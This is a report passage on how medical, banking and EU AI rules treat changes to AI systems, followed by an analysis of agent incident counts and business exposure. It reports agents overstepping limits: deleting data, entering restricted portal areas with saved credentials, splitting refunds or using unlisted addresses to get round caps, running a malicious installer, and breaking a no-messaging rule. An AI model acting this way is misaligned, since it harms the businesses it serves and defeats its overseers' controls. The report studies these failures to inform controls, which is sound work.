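OpenAI didn't need a regulator's approval to run the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. But in some industries, a company needs approval before it sells software that makes important decisions, or must satisfy inspectors when it uses such software. Approval is based on tests of one version, and those tests predict the software's behavior less well once its model, prompt or memory changes. Medical-device regulators, bank regulators and the European Union (EU), in its rules for AI systems, differ on how far an approval still applies after such a change.

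### Locked and adaptive algorithms in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, including software that reads scans or monitors patients. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software as a Medical Device*, distinguished two kinds of algorithm. A locked algorithm doesn't change with use and always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so it might give a different result for the same scan a month later.

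A locked algorithm is a static tool. An agent with a frozen model and no memory doesn't change with use but may still give different results for the same input, so it meets only half of the definition of "locked". It isn't adaptive in the FDA's sense either.

The FDA's ordinary rule on changes suits software that rarely changes. The maker of a cleared device has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. The maker of a model that could improve with each month's data would have to apply repeatedly or hold the improvements back.

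### The predetermined change control plan

To deal with this, the FDA's 2019 paper proposed that makers should describe future changes in advance. Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. If it authorises both, the maker can later make the changes in the plan without another application. The plan has three parts:

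- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests a new version must pass and the way it will reach users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both separately and in combination.

One of the FDA's examples in 2019 was intensive-care software that analyses a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on data from more patients to reduce false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the current version detects 95 per cent of unstable episodes. The plan allows retraining but no new kinds of input. A new version must give at least 10 per cent fewer false alarms, and the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate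 must be above 93 per cent.

The retrained version gives a fifth fewer false alarms and detects 190 of 200 test episodes, which is again 95 per cent. But with 200 episodes the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be as low as 92 per cent, and the maker can't release it. If the version detected 950 of 1,000 episodes, the margin would be about 1.4 points and the version would pass. A maker that writes a plan therefore has to consider the size of the test as well as the pass mark.

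Now suppose the maker discovers that the software can predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. Nurses might value this more than fewer false alarms, but it is a new claim about what the device does. The plan doesn't cover it, so the maker would have to go back to the FDA.

Some makers have used such plans for years. In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance along with a plan for future changes to it. The software helps staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart.

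Devices that keep learning while in use are much rarer. In 2019 the FDA noted that the AI devices it had authorised were typically locked before sale. Its later guidance allows plans to include automatic updates, but as of 2025 no authorised device was publicly known to keep retraining a shared model on its patients' data. Such a device would be easy to miss, because the FDA's public list of AI devices doesn't record which algorithms are locked.

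The iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023 and is already on sale, adapts in a narrower way. It sets its initial dosing from the wearer's body weight, then adjusts it to that person's needs. The pump is arguably adaptive under the 2019 definition. But its method of adjustment stays the same, and what it learns about one wearer doesn't affect anyone else's pump. When an agent's memory is shared between users, what it learns from one user can affect its behavior with others.

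A change control plan can stop a bad update only if the tests cover the fault, and OpenAI's evaluations of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o didn't cover that update's fault. The plan also applies only to changes made by the manufacturer. If a hospital starts admitting older patients, its alarm software may perform worse even though no one has modified it.

It would be hard to write such a plan for an agent with memory, because every stored case is a small change whose effect depends on future requests. The maker could instead limit what memory can affect. For example, the agent might learn how a doctor likes reports worded, while a locked model makes the diagnosis.

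### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

Banks use statistical models to decide on loans, detect fraud and estimate their possible losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risks of these models. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks trusted models that underestimated how much losses would coincide under extreme stress.

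SR 11-7 called for an inventory of models, with a named owner for each. Before the bank relied on a model, people who hadn't built it had to check its design, data and results. They needed enough expertise and standing in the bank to get the model changed. The guidance called this "effective challenge". After a model passed this check, the bank still had to monitor it and review it at least once a year.

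Part of the later checking was outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, but 300 do. If borrowers default independently, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 30, so the model or its surroundings have probably changed. Outcomes analysis can detect such a change whether or not anybody altered the software, which a change control plan for a medical device isn't guaranteed to do.

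### The replacement and its gap

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the OCC published as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, validation and monitoring, but gives banks more freedom in how they apply them. The timing of validation now depends on factors such as a model's purpose and how often it changes. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

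A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a large bank used versions of the three refund programs to handle disputed card payments, the guidance would cover the frozen classifier but not the rule-based program or the agent.

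Leaving out the rule-based program is defensible because staff can read and test its rules, although Knight Capital's losses show that they may not do so. The reason for leaving out the agent is weaker, because rapid change may make a fixed framework unsuitable but also makes old test results less reliable and repeated checks more important. American Banker agrees that the framework didn't fit and thinks the OCC was right to remove it, but objects that the agencies put nothing in its place.

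### What still binds a bank

A bank that uses an agent remains subject to the law. If the agent discriminates between borrowers, for example, the fair-lending laws apply just as they would if a loan officer did so. In the same guidance, the Federal Reserve warns that supervisors may act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. It also expects a bank's own risk management to determine the controls on tools the guidance doesn't cover. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, repeated this expectation for generative and agentic AI on 1 May.

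The agencies also promised a request for information (a public call for comments) on banks' use of AI, including agents. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the request would come "in the near future". On 9 July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned, and it apparently had not appeared by the end of November. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third agency behind SR 26-2, has issued a request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns how the FDIC inspects banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

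In October, without waiting for the comments, US regulators were asking banks how they limit agents, record the agents' decisions and shut them down, according to a Reuters report in the Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). State supervisors, who oversee about 79 per cent of US banks, had published their own list of questions and risk tiers in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

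The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's new term for AI. Its main principle is that controls should depend on the consequences of failure, not on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

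The framework goes further than SR 26-2 on changes. Under it, a single validation may not be enough when results vary between runs, or when updates, prompts or vendors alter a system's behaviour, according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Steptoe adds that new permissions can change an agent's risk even if its model stays the same. A bank that raised its dispute agent's payment limit from $100 to $5,000 would have a much riskier agent without any software update.

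The framework also suggests writing down an agent's purpose in testable terms. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC's view that activity outside this purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". On this basis, a bank should treat a split refund as a failure even if the customer deserved the money. This rule is useful for agents because checking only the results would miss an agent that reached the right result by getting round a limit.

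All of this is advice to examiners. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. An examiner may ask whether a bank retested its agent after the vendor's last update, but no rule specific to agents requires that retest.

### The EU's AI Act and substantial modification

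The AI Act defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy, infers from its input how to produce outputs, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so the definition covers a frozen classifier as well as an agent that learns. It doesn't cover software that only follows rules people wrote.

Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. These requirements would usually not apply to an ordinary refund agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places customer-service agents mainly under the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless the agent also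 takes part in decisions about credit or insurance.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system goes on sale or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A business that substantially modifies a system it bought can take on the provider's legal duties.

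Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The FDA's change control plan is similar, but the FDA reviews every plan, whereas providers of most high-risk systems in the EU, including those for recruitment and credit, assess their own. A badly written plan could therefore go unnoticed until a market authority investigated.

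Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a recruitment agent records which applicants managers liked. It mostly shortlists graduates of two universities, so managers mostly interview and praise those graduates, and the agent then favours them more strongly. It gets no feedback on how well the applicants it rejected would have done. A frozen ranking model with the same bias would also reject good applicants, but its bias wouldn't grow with use.

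None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Under amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives both dates. Systems on the market by those dates generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, so some providers will have a reason to avoid major changes to old software.

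### Can drift be a modification?

The AI Act's definition of substantial modification fits a new release well, but it is less clear how the definition applies when an agent's behaviour shifts without one. Nannini and colleagues divide this problem into three cases, which the recruitment agent can illustrate.

In the first case, the agent chooses among the tools listed in its documentation, or adjusts to information within a session. The provider foresaw and tested this, so it isn't a substantial modification. In the second, the agent retrains its model on applicants' data after launch. If the assessment didn't cover that learning, the change may well be a substantial modification. In the third, the agent's behavior drifts in a way no one planned, for example when months of stored memories change whom it shortlists, or when it finds a new way to combine its tools.

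Nannini and colleagues argue that in the third case, the provider must work out whether the agent's behaviour has moved outside the range it originally assessed, because otherwise it can't know whether that assessment still holds. But an agent's results vary from run to run anyway, so the provider can't distinguish drift from ordinary variation unless it records the agent's memory, tools and rules at each point and can replay its decisions. They conclude that no one can lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if its drift can't be traced. They wrote in April 2026 as if this were already the law, but the postponement means that it could not be before December 2027.

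Article 3(23) gives this argument some support because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the change. But a provider could reply that it assessed memory as a feature, and that an agent which fills its memory is working as designed, much as a database doesn't become a new product when someone adds a record. The second condition also limits the argument, because a change in behaviour doesn't always affect compliance. It wouldn't if the recruitment agent started to write longer emails, but it clearly would if the agent began to reject most women, whatever the cause.

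Perhaps the strongest part of the argument is that the Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs and monitor performance after sale. A provider that can't detect drift may fail those duties even if a court decided that drift was never a "modification". Nannini and colleagues recommend regular snapshots of the agent's memory, tools and rules, automatic comparison with the assessed behaviour, and a written procedure for deciding when to reassess. The European Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, so providers have to choose the thresholds for reassessment themselves.

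### Where the three sets of rules differ

| Change | Medical device in the US | Bank in the US | High-risk system under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining that the maker planned | Allowed under an authorised plan if the new version passes | For a traditional model, the bank decides how much to revalidate | Allowed if the provider fixed it in advance and documented it |
| Vendor update to an agent's language model | New application if the effect on safety could be significant and no plan covers it | No specific rule, but examiners may ask about retesting | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose |
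| Memory that alters decisions | Hard to describe in a plan | No specific rule, but examiners may look for activity outside the agent's purpose | Disputed |
| New kinds of customers or patients | Not a modification, so the plan may not apply | Monitoring should detect it in a traditional model | Monitoring after sale should detect it |

The FDA's approach is the strictest about planned changes, because an outside body checks the tests before the maker can use them. It works poorly for changes that have no specific date or author. Bank guidance is the best for detecting those changes, because it calls for comparing a model's predictions with actual results throughout the model's life, but it doesn't cover agents. The AI Act covers agents and will be legally binding, but only for high-risk uses, and its central term is still open to interpretation.

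All three sets of rules also depend on someone knowing what has changed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft helped to fund, argues that regulation assumes a company can foresee and control the risks of its activities. With agents, the knowledge needed to do this is split between the developer, who knows the model's weaknesses, and the customer, who knows how it will be used. Under SR 26-2, banks are asked to validate vendors' traditional models even when they can't see the code. They could validate agents too by regularly testing them on their own cases.

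None of the three sets of rules would necessarily have detected the pricing programs that learned to keep prices high, because each program stayed within its purpose. Assessing one system at a time can miss harm that arises when systems interact. Under SR 26-2, banks should consider how models interact and share assumptions, but only for models within a single bank.

### The cost of waiting for approval

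Checks can do harm by delaying good updates. Suppose a new version of the intensive-care software would detect three more unstable episodes a month across all hospitals, and a review takes four months. The delay would cause 12 missed episodes. Suppose also that one update in ten is faulty and would cause 40 missed episodes before the maker withdrew it. A review that caught every faulty update would prevent an average of 4 missed episodes per update, but delaying the good updates would cause an average of about 11. If a faulty update caused 200 missed episodes, the review would prevent an average of 20, more than it caused.

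Bankers make a similar complaint about SR 11-7. American Banker reports that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed their adoption. A second opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says SR 11-7 was meant to prevent the use of bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models.

The agencies seem to share this concern. In 2025 the OCC clarified that small community banks didn't have to validate their models every year. The agencies have also proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers, partly because banks read it as a set of strict requirements and it discouraged them from working with newer companies, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, however, has urged the regulators to reverse changes that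 limit examiners' powers, because she thinks the changes leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks, FedScoop reports.

Neither side has produced much data. Industry critics of SR 11-7 don't say how many projects it has delayed or what those projects were worth. There is also no count of the harmful updates its checks prevented, and banks have little reason to publicise models that failed validation.

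A change control plan shortens the delay for updates the maker can foresee. If the intensive-care software's maker could run the agreed tests in two weeks, the wait would lead to between one and two missed episodes instead of 12. The maker would still need the longer review for the 15-minute prediction, which might be the more valuable improvement.

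## Which business decisions are most exposed

A business can't supervise every automated decision equally closely, so it has to know which ones could cause the largest losses. Losses tend to be largest when a decision is hard to undo, nobody has to confirm it, and errors take a long time to notice.

### The cases compared

| Case | Goal-seeking? | Adaptive? | Speed of harm | Reversible? | Time to detection | Who bore the loss | What a static tool would have done |
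|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | No | No | 45 minutes | No | Minutes after the market opened | Knight and other investors | It was one |
| Horizon | No | No | Years | Only partly, through compensation | 20 years until a court confirmed it | Postmasters | It was one |
| Replit | Yes | Within the task | One session | Yes, by a rollback | Days at most | A customer | Deleted the data only if someone had programmed it to |
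| PocketOS | Yes | Within the task | 9 seconds | Data recovered after two days | By the next day | PocketOS and car rental firms | Used the token only to manage web addresses |
| GPT-4o update | No | Through a model update | Days | The update, but not advice that users had followed | Days | Users | Answered as before |
| Refund simulation | Yes | Through memory | Sudden, after 50 to 60 requests | Not tested | At the next test | Nobody, as it was simulated | Kept applying the policy |
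| German petrol stations | Probably | Probably | Gradual | No | Years, by researchers | Drivers | Possibly kept prices high too, by matching rivals |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Through shared messages and training | 3 days | Partly | 3 days at Hugging Face, 10 at OpenAI | Hugging Face | Reported a failed test |
| Medicare portal | Yes | Within the task | One task | Unclear | At least six weeks | Services Australia | Recorded an error |

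Among the cases in this report, static software caused the largest known loss to a single business (Knight) and the worst harm to individuals (Horizon). A business that replaced all its agents with static programs would still need limits, monitoring and a way to hear complaints. But in most cases involving an agent, a static tool with the same permissions would have stopped or carried on as before.

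Slow harm can cost more than fast harm because people take longer to notice it. PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds, but the company knew by the next day and could start to recover. Horizon's false shortfalls appeared one branch at a time, and the Post Office treated them as real for about 20 years. It also had little financial reason to look for faults, since it could make postmasters cover the shortfalls. In many of these cases, someone other than the software's owner bore much of the loss, so the owner's accounts would have given little warning.

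All these cases became public because they were serious or because researchers chose to study them, so they can help explain how losses grow, but not how often each kind of software fails.

### Incident counts

Wang and colleagues have the most useful breakdown of agent incidents. They found 199 incidents, all first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, that met their conditions for being recreated. A source had to confirm the incident, an action the agent chose had to have caused the harm, and it had to be possible to reproduce the incident without training a model.

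| Setting | Incidents | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 67 | Untrusted instruction (27), wrong target (21) |
| Vendors' own evaluations | 30 | Goal overreach (21) |
| Tools and extensions that agents load | 28 | Untrusted component (17) |
| Enterprise agents | 17 | Untrusted instruction (15) |
| Browser agents | 17 | Untrusted instruction (12) |
| Personal assistants | 15 | Untrusted instruction (9) |
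| Payments and trading | 10 | Untrusted instruction (4), unchecked authority (4) |
| Several agents working together | 8 | Untrusted instruction (3), goal overreach (3) |
| Customer-facing agents | 5 | Untrusted instruction (2), fabrication (2) |
| Cloud operations | 2 | Untrusted instruction (1), unchecked authority (1) |

The total combines different kinds of evidence. Of the incidents, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, 28 came from vendors' evaluations, and 10 from reports on attack campaigns. Only the remaining 72 caused harm in ordinary use, and 62 of those had no attacker. Hidden instructions in text accounted for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 harmful incidents. Most of the harmful incidents happened because the agent acted on the wrong target (23) or had unchecked authority (21). The most common result was lost data, in 32 cases.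 In one, a user told an OpenClaw assistant to suggest deletions but not carry them out. The assistant lost that instruction when it condensed its record of a long conversation, and it deleted more than 200 emails.

Untrusted text can still be dangerous despite the low number of real attacks, because vendors may have fixed some of the flaws before criminals used them, and victims may not notice a theft of data. The labels are also uncertain. When an AI model labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the original labels, its labels matched the originals on the cause in 55 incidents and on whether there was an attacker in 66. Those disagreements are too few to overturn the finding that most of the harm involved no attacker.

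A count from Cyera, a data-security company, is larger and less precise. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 incidents, 188 of them without an outside attacker. They list 65 deletions, 30 disruptions of services or physical systems, 23 cases of false or corrupted records that went unnoticed, and 19 financial losses. Another 59 incidents concern access controls and 22 concern exposed data. These categories add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188, and they don't explain the difference.

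Cyera, which sells protection against such incidents, counts them broadly. Its examples include a customer database that Sears, not an agent, left publicly accessible, and the AWS outage that Amazon denies Kiro caused. Three examples involve a bill of exactly $47,000, so some of them may be versions of the same story. Deletion is the most common harm in both counts, but the counts share some public sources, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

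Neither count gives a failure rate, because the number of public reports also depends on how many tasks agents perform and what share of incidents becomes public. Suppose agents performed 100 million coding tasks and 1 million payment tasks, and half of the coding incidents but a tenth of the payment incidents became public. The 67 coding reports would represent 134 incidents, or about 1.3 per million tasks. The 10 payment reports would represent 100 incidents, or 100 per million tasks, a rate about 75 times as high despite far fewer reports.

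Nobody knows how often agents really fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 public disclosures, warns that it can't support estimates of failure rates because it has no count of agents in use. Reporting is also uneven, since programmers often post publicly about a deleted folder, while a bank has good reasons to keep a mistaken payment private. Wang and colleagues found 63 incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026, but wider use of agents could explain the whole increase.

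Surveys have a similar weakness, because they count a firm with one incident in ten million tasks the same as a firm with one in ten. In a survey that the security company Zenity commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 53 per cent of organisations said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports an even higher share with incidents in another survey, for Token Security. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) found that staff widely use AI tools their employers don't know about, so some firms couldn't calculate their own incident rate either.

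### Six conditions that raise exposure

Without failure rates, a business can still work out what would make a failure expensive. In symbols, exposure is

*E* = *N* × *q* × *C* × *T* × (1 − *r*)

for *N* decisions a day, an error rate *q*, a cost *C* per error, *T* days to detection and a recovered share *r*. Six conditions make these factors worse:

- Irreversible actions reduce *r*. A business can restore a file from a backup, but it may never see a mistaken payment again.
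- Unchecked authority raises *C*, because no person or limit stops a large error.
- High volume raises *N*, so even a small error rate becomes expensive.
- Late feedback raises *T*. Misleading feedback can raise *q* too, if the software learns to repeat errors that looked like successes.
- Untrusted input lets an outsider choose the error. An agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 ordinary requests may make it every time for a thief who has found the right wording.
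- Other adaptive parties, such as rivals' pricing programs or organised fraudsters, change their behaviour in response to the software. An error rate from last month's tests may therefore no longer apply.

Because the factors multiply, doubling three of them makes exposure eight times as large. For the same reason, a business can greatly reduce its exposure by fixing only one. If it can undo an action completely, *r* is close to 1 and the exposure is small even when the agent often makes mistakes.

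Frequent decisions give a firm more evidence of how well its software works, which offsets some of the risk of making so many. A firm that makes one acquisition a year may never learn whether its software gives good advice on acquisitions.

Irreversibility, authority and volume affect both static tools and agents. Misleading feedback matters most for software that learns from it, and hidden instructions work only on software that can read them as instructions.

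### A scale for irreversibility

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a way for insurers to price the losses that agents cause. Part of it is a scale from 0 to 1 for how hard an action is to undo. These are some of its values:

| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Reading, searching or a trial run | 0.00 |
| Changing a file that has saved versions | 0.10 |
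| Adding to a database that allows a rollback | 0.20 |
| Changing a file without saved versions | 0.60 |
| Deleting something that can be restored | 0.70 |
| Sending an email or other outside message | 0.80 |
| Completing a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Permanent deletion | 1.00 |

The scale acts as a gate in the formula for the risk of each action:

*risk* = *α*(*w*<sub>1</sub>*b* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*u* + *w*<sub>3</sub>*t* + *w*<sub>4</sub>*c*)

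Here *α* is the action's irreversibility, *b* is how much it could affect, *u* is the agent's uncertainty about it, *t* is when it occurs within the task, and *c* is how clearly a loss could be traced to the agent from the records. The weights *w* depend on the kind of work. If *α* is zero, the score is zero, however uncertain the agent is.

In an invented example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then converts a company's live database. Most of its ten steps only read or test something. The repair has an irreversibility of 0.15 and a risk score of 0.08, while the conversion has an irreversibility of 0.90 and a risk score of 0.62. Xu and colleagues combine the ten risk scores into a 22 per cent chance of failure and, with $29,200 at stake, an expected loss of $6,453. Their suggested rule would stop the agent just before the conversion, and someone could then ask for the trial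 run it had skipped.

The researchers chose the values on the scale by judgement, not by measuring past losses. The formula also starts from a 4.7 per cent chance of failure even when the agent has only read files. An expert reviewed 300 sampled labels for reasonableness and accepted 295 unchanged, but did not test whether the sums of money were right. The overall score had limited power to rank risk across 5,000 real coding sessions. It ranked a riskier session above a safer one 64 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.64), compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

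The scale also measures whether a computer can undo an action, which may differ from whether a person can recover from it. Rejecting a job applicant may only change a database entry, which scores 0.20 because the employer could reverse it, but the job may have gone to someone else by then. Reading scores zero, even though a person who has read a confidential file can't unread it. The value of a technical action also depends on the system it affects. Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the volume that the agent deleted, so the deletion was harder to reverse than it might have looked. Xu and colleagues tell users to change the values when backups or approval steps differ. For decisions about people, a business would have to score the effect on the person separately.

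### Six kinds of business decision

| Decisions | What raises exposure most | Evidence about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Data and IT operations | Irreversible deletion, unchecked authority, untrusted tools | Strongest, with many incidents and controlled rebuilds |
| Payments and trading | Large irreversible payments, untrusted input | Few public incidents |
| Pricing | Other adaptive parties, misleading feedback | Good simulations and one large field study, but a disputed cause |
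| Customer remedies | High volume, misleading feedback | Experiments and one poorly documented business case |
| Credit and hiring | Late and one-sided feedback, high volume | Thin |
| Clinical decisions | Irreversible harm, late feedback | Thin |

The risks are best documented in data and IT operations, where agents often hold broad permissions and a single command can delete years of work. Agents may also use access that nobody meant them to use. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Medicare incident, five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. None did so in 30 control sessions. Add-on tools are another weakness. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious add-on's installer in 28 of 30 repeated sessions. But a business can reduce its exposure more cheaply here than in other areas, because separate backups let it restore deleted work after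 a delay.

Payments are harder to reverse. The 10 public incidents in payments and trading include a wallet agent's mistaken transfer of $441,000. GPT-5.6-luna avoided that mistake in all 60 repeated attempts, but its failure rate could still be about 5 per cent. At that rate, a firm that makes 20 large transfers a day would average one failure a day. Invoices and payment requests also come from outsiders, so a thief can write the text that the agent reads. The evidence on trading is mostly anecdotal. Halamish and Tokarev mention an agent that lost 62 per cent of its capital in 17 days, but they don't say how a fixed trading rule would have done in the same market.

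In pricing and customer remedies, a single error is less of a danger than a gradual change that looks like success because profits or ratings rise. A shop can change a price within minutes, but that won't reverse past charges or prevent a lawsuit.

Credit and hiring decisions give the slowest feedback. A borrower may take years to default, and a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. An agent that learns from its own choices could therefore develop the same feedback loop as the recruitment agent.

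Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that an agent's reasons can change while its overall results stay the same. A bank might approve 60 per cent of applicants both before and after a model update without noticing that it now rejects different people. On their 10-point scale of potential harm, an agent that can make credit decisions or write to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10, while one that advises a person scores 5. They support their framework with arguments and a simulation of 17 agents, not data from banks.

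Clinical errors can be the most serious, but a clinician usually makes the final decision when software helps diagnose a patient. Exposure would therefore rise sharply if an agent could order treatment on its own.

None of the ten settings that Wang and colleagues used deals specifically with lending, hiring or medicine. These decisions rank high because of the six conditions, not because of a record of agent failures. The lack of reported failures isn't reassuring, because a rejected applicant may have no way of knowing that an agent made a mistake.

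### Refunds and bank transfers

An invented example shows how easily a business could watch the wrong decision. Suppose a retailer's software pays 2,000 refunds a day at £40 each and gets 1 per cent wrong. It loses £800 a day. The same firm makes 20 bank transfers a day of £200,000 each. Its software gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong, and the firm never recovers 90 per cent of that money. The average loss is

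20 × 0.001 × £200,000 × 0.9 = £3,600 a day

Wrong transfers therefore lose the business 4.5 times as much money on average as wrong refunds, although the software's error rate for transfers is a tenth of its rate for refunds. But a wrong transfer occurs only about once in 50 days, and each one costs £180,000. A 30-day month has a 55 per cent chance of passing without one (0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55), so a manager who looked at last month's losses would probably see £24,000 from refunds and nothing from transfers.

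These figures would be the same for a static tool and an agent as long as their error rates were the same. But suppose the refund agent learns from ratings and its error rate doubles every month without anyone noticing.

| 30-day month | Constant error rate | Error rate that doubles |
|---|---|---|
| First | £24,000 (1%) | £24,000 (1%) |
| Second | £24,000 (1%) | £48,000 (2%) |
| Third | £24,000 (1%) | £96,000 (4%) |
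| Total | £72,000 | £168,000 |

Even then, the transfers would cost more over the three months, at an average of £324,000. If the doubling continued, total refund losses would overtake transfer losses early in the fifth month. By then the agent would be getting 16 per cent of refunds wrong, and someone would very likely notice. Rapid growth is dangerous mainly in the early months, when the losses are small enough to look normal.

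The two decisions also need different checks. If a person can check a transfer for £15, checking all 20 would cost £300 a day and save £1,800 even if it caught only half of the errors. At £2 per check, checking every refund would cost £4,000 a day, five times the loss it could prevent.

The retailer should check a random sample of refunds. If staff checked 100 a day, they would expect to find 10 errors in ten days at the normal rate and 20 once the rate had doubled, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. If the retailer then corrected the agent, the extra loss would be about £8,000 instead of £96,000. The checks would cost £18,000 over 90 days.

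### How firms limit agents now

Most large firms seem to restrict their agents tightly. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) cites a survey of 500 firms by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60 per cent said that their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12 per cent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Amit Verma of Neuron7.ai, an engineer quoted in the article, recommends letting an agent take some actions directly, requiring confirmation for others, and never giving it access to the rest. Others prefer several narrow agents to one with access to everything, so that a mistake can't spread as far.

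It's harder to find out how well such limits work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed how the agent used its tools, and 37 showed what records it kept. Only 6 made clear where a person or rule could stop the agent, and only 2 made clear how to recover from a bad action. Companies may have controls that they don't publish, but a buyer who relies on public documents will often learn how to reconstruct a mistake but not how to prevent or repair it.

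Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of control. They then adapted some of their scenarios so that the agent could do the same harm in a slightly different way. The totals below combine their results for five models.

| Control | Sessions with harm | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels or an AI monitor | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as spending caps and limited credentials | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
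| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The adapted versions covered fewer incidents, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, the increase for tool checks is a useful warning. Many of those checks targeted a particular form of action. In one scenario, a check blocked certain addresses on a website, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched the same kind of data from an unlisted address in all three attempts. The shop's $100 refund limit has the same flaw. A cap on the total refund per customer per order would also stop the split payment.

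A check can also be too loose to detect changes to what someone approved. In the rebuild of an add-on that changed after approval, the agent did harm in 15 of 16 sessions when the system recognised the add-on by name, and in none of 16 when the system compared the add-on's full description with the approved one before each use.

Agents again broke a written rule in a partial rebuild of the Hugging Face incident. Of 50 agents that couldn't finish their task, 39 asked for help on a shared message board despite a rule against messaging other agents. In a separate run, the configuration listed a read-only service instead of the board, and none of the 70 agents posted on the board. Hiding a tempting option from an agent, or better still blocking access to it, therefore looks safer than telling the agent not to use it.

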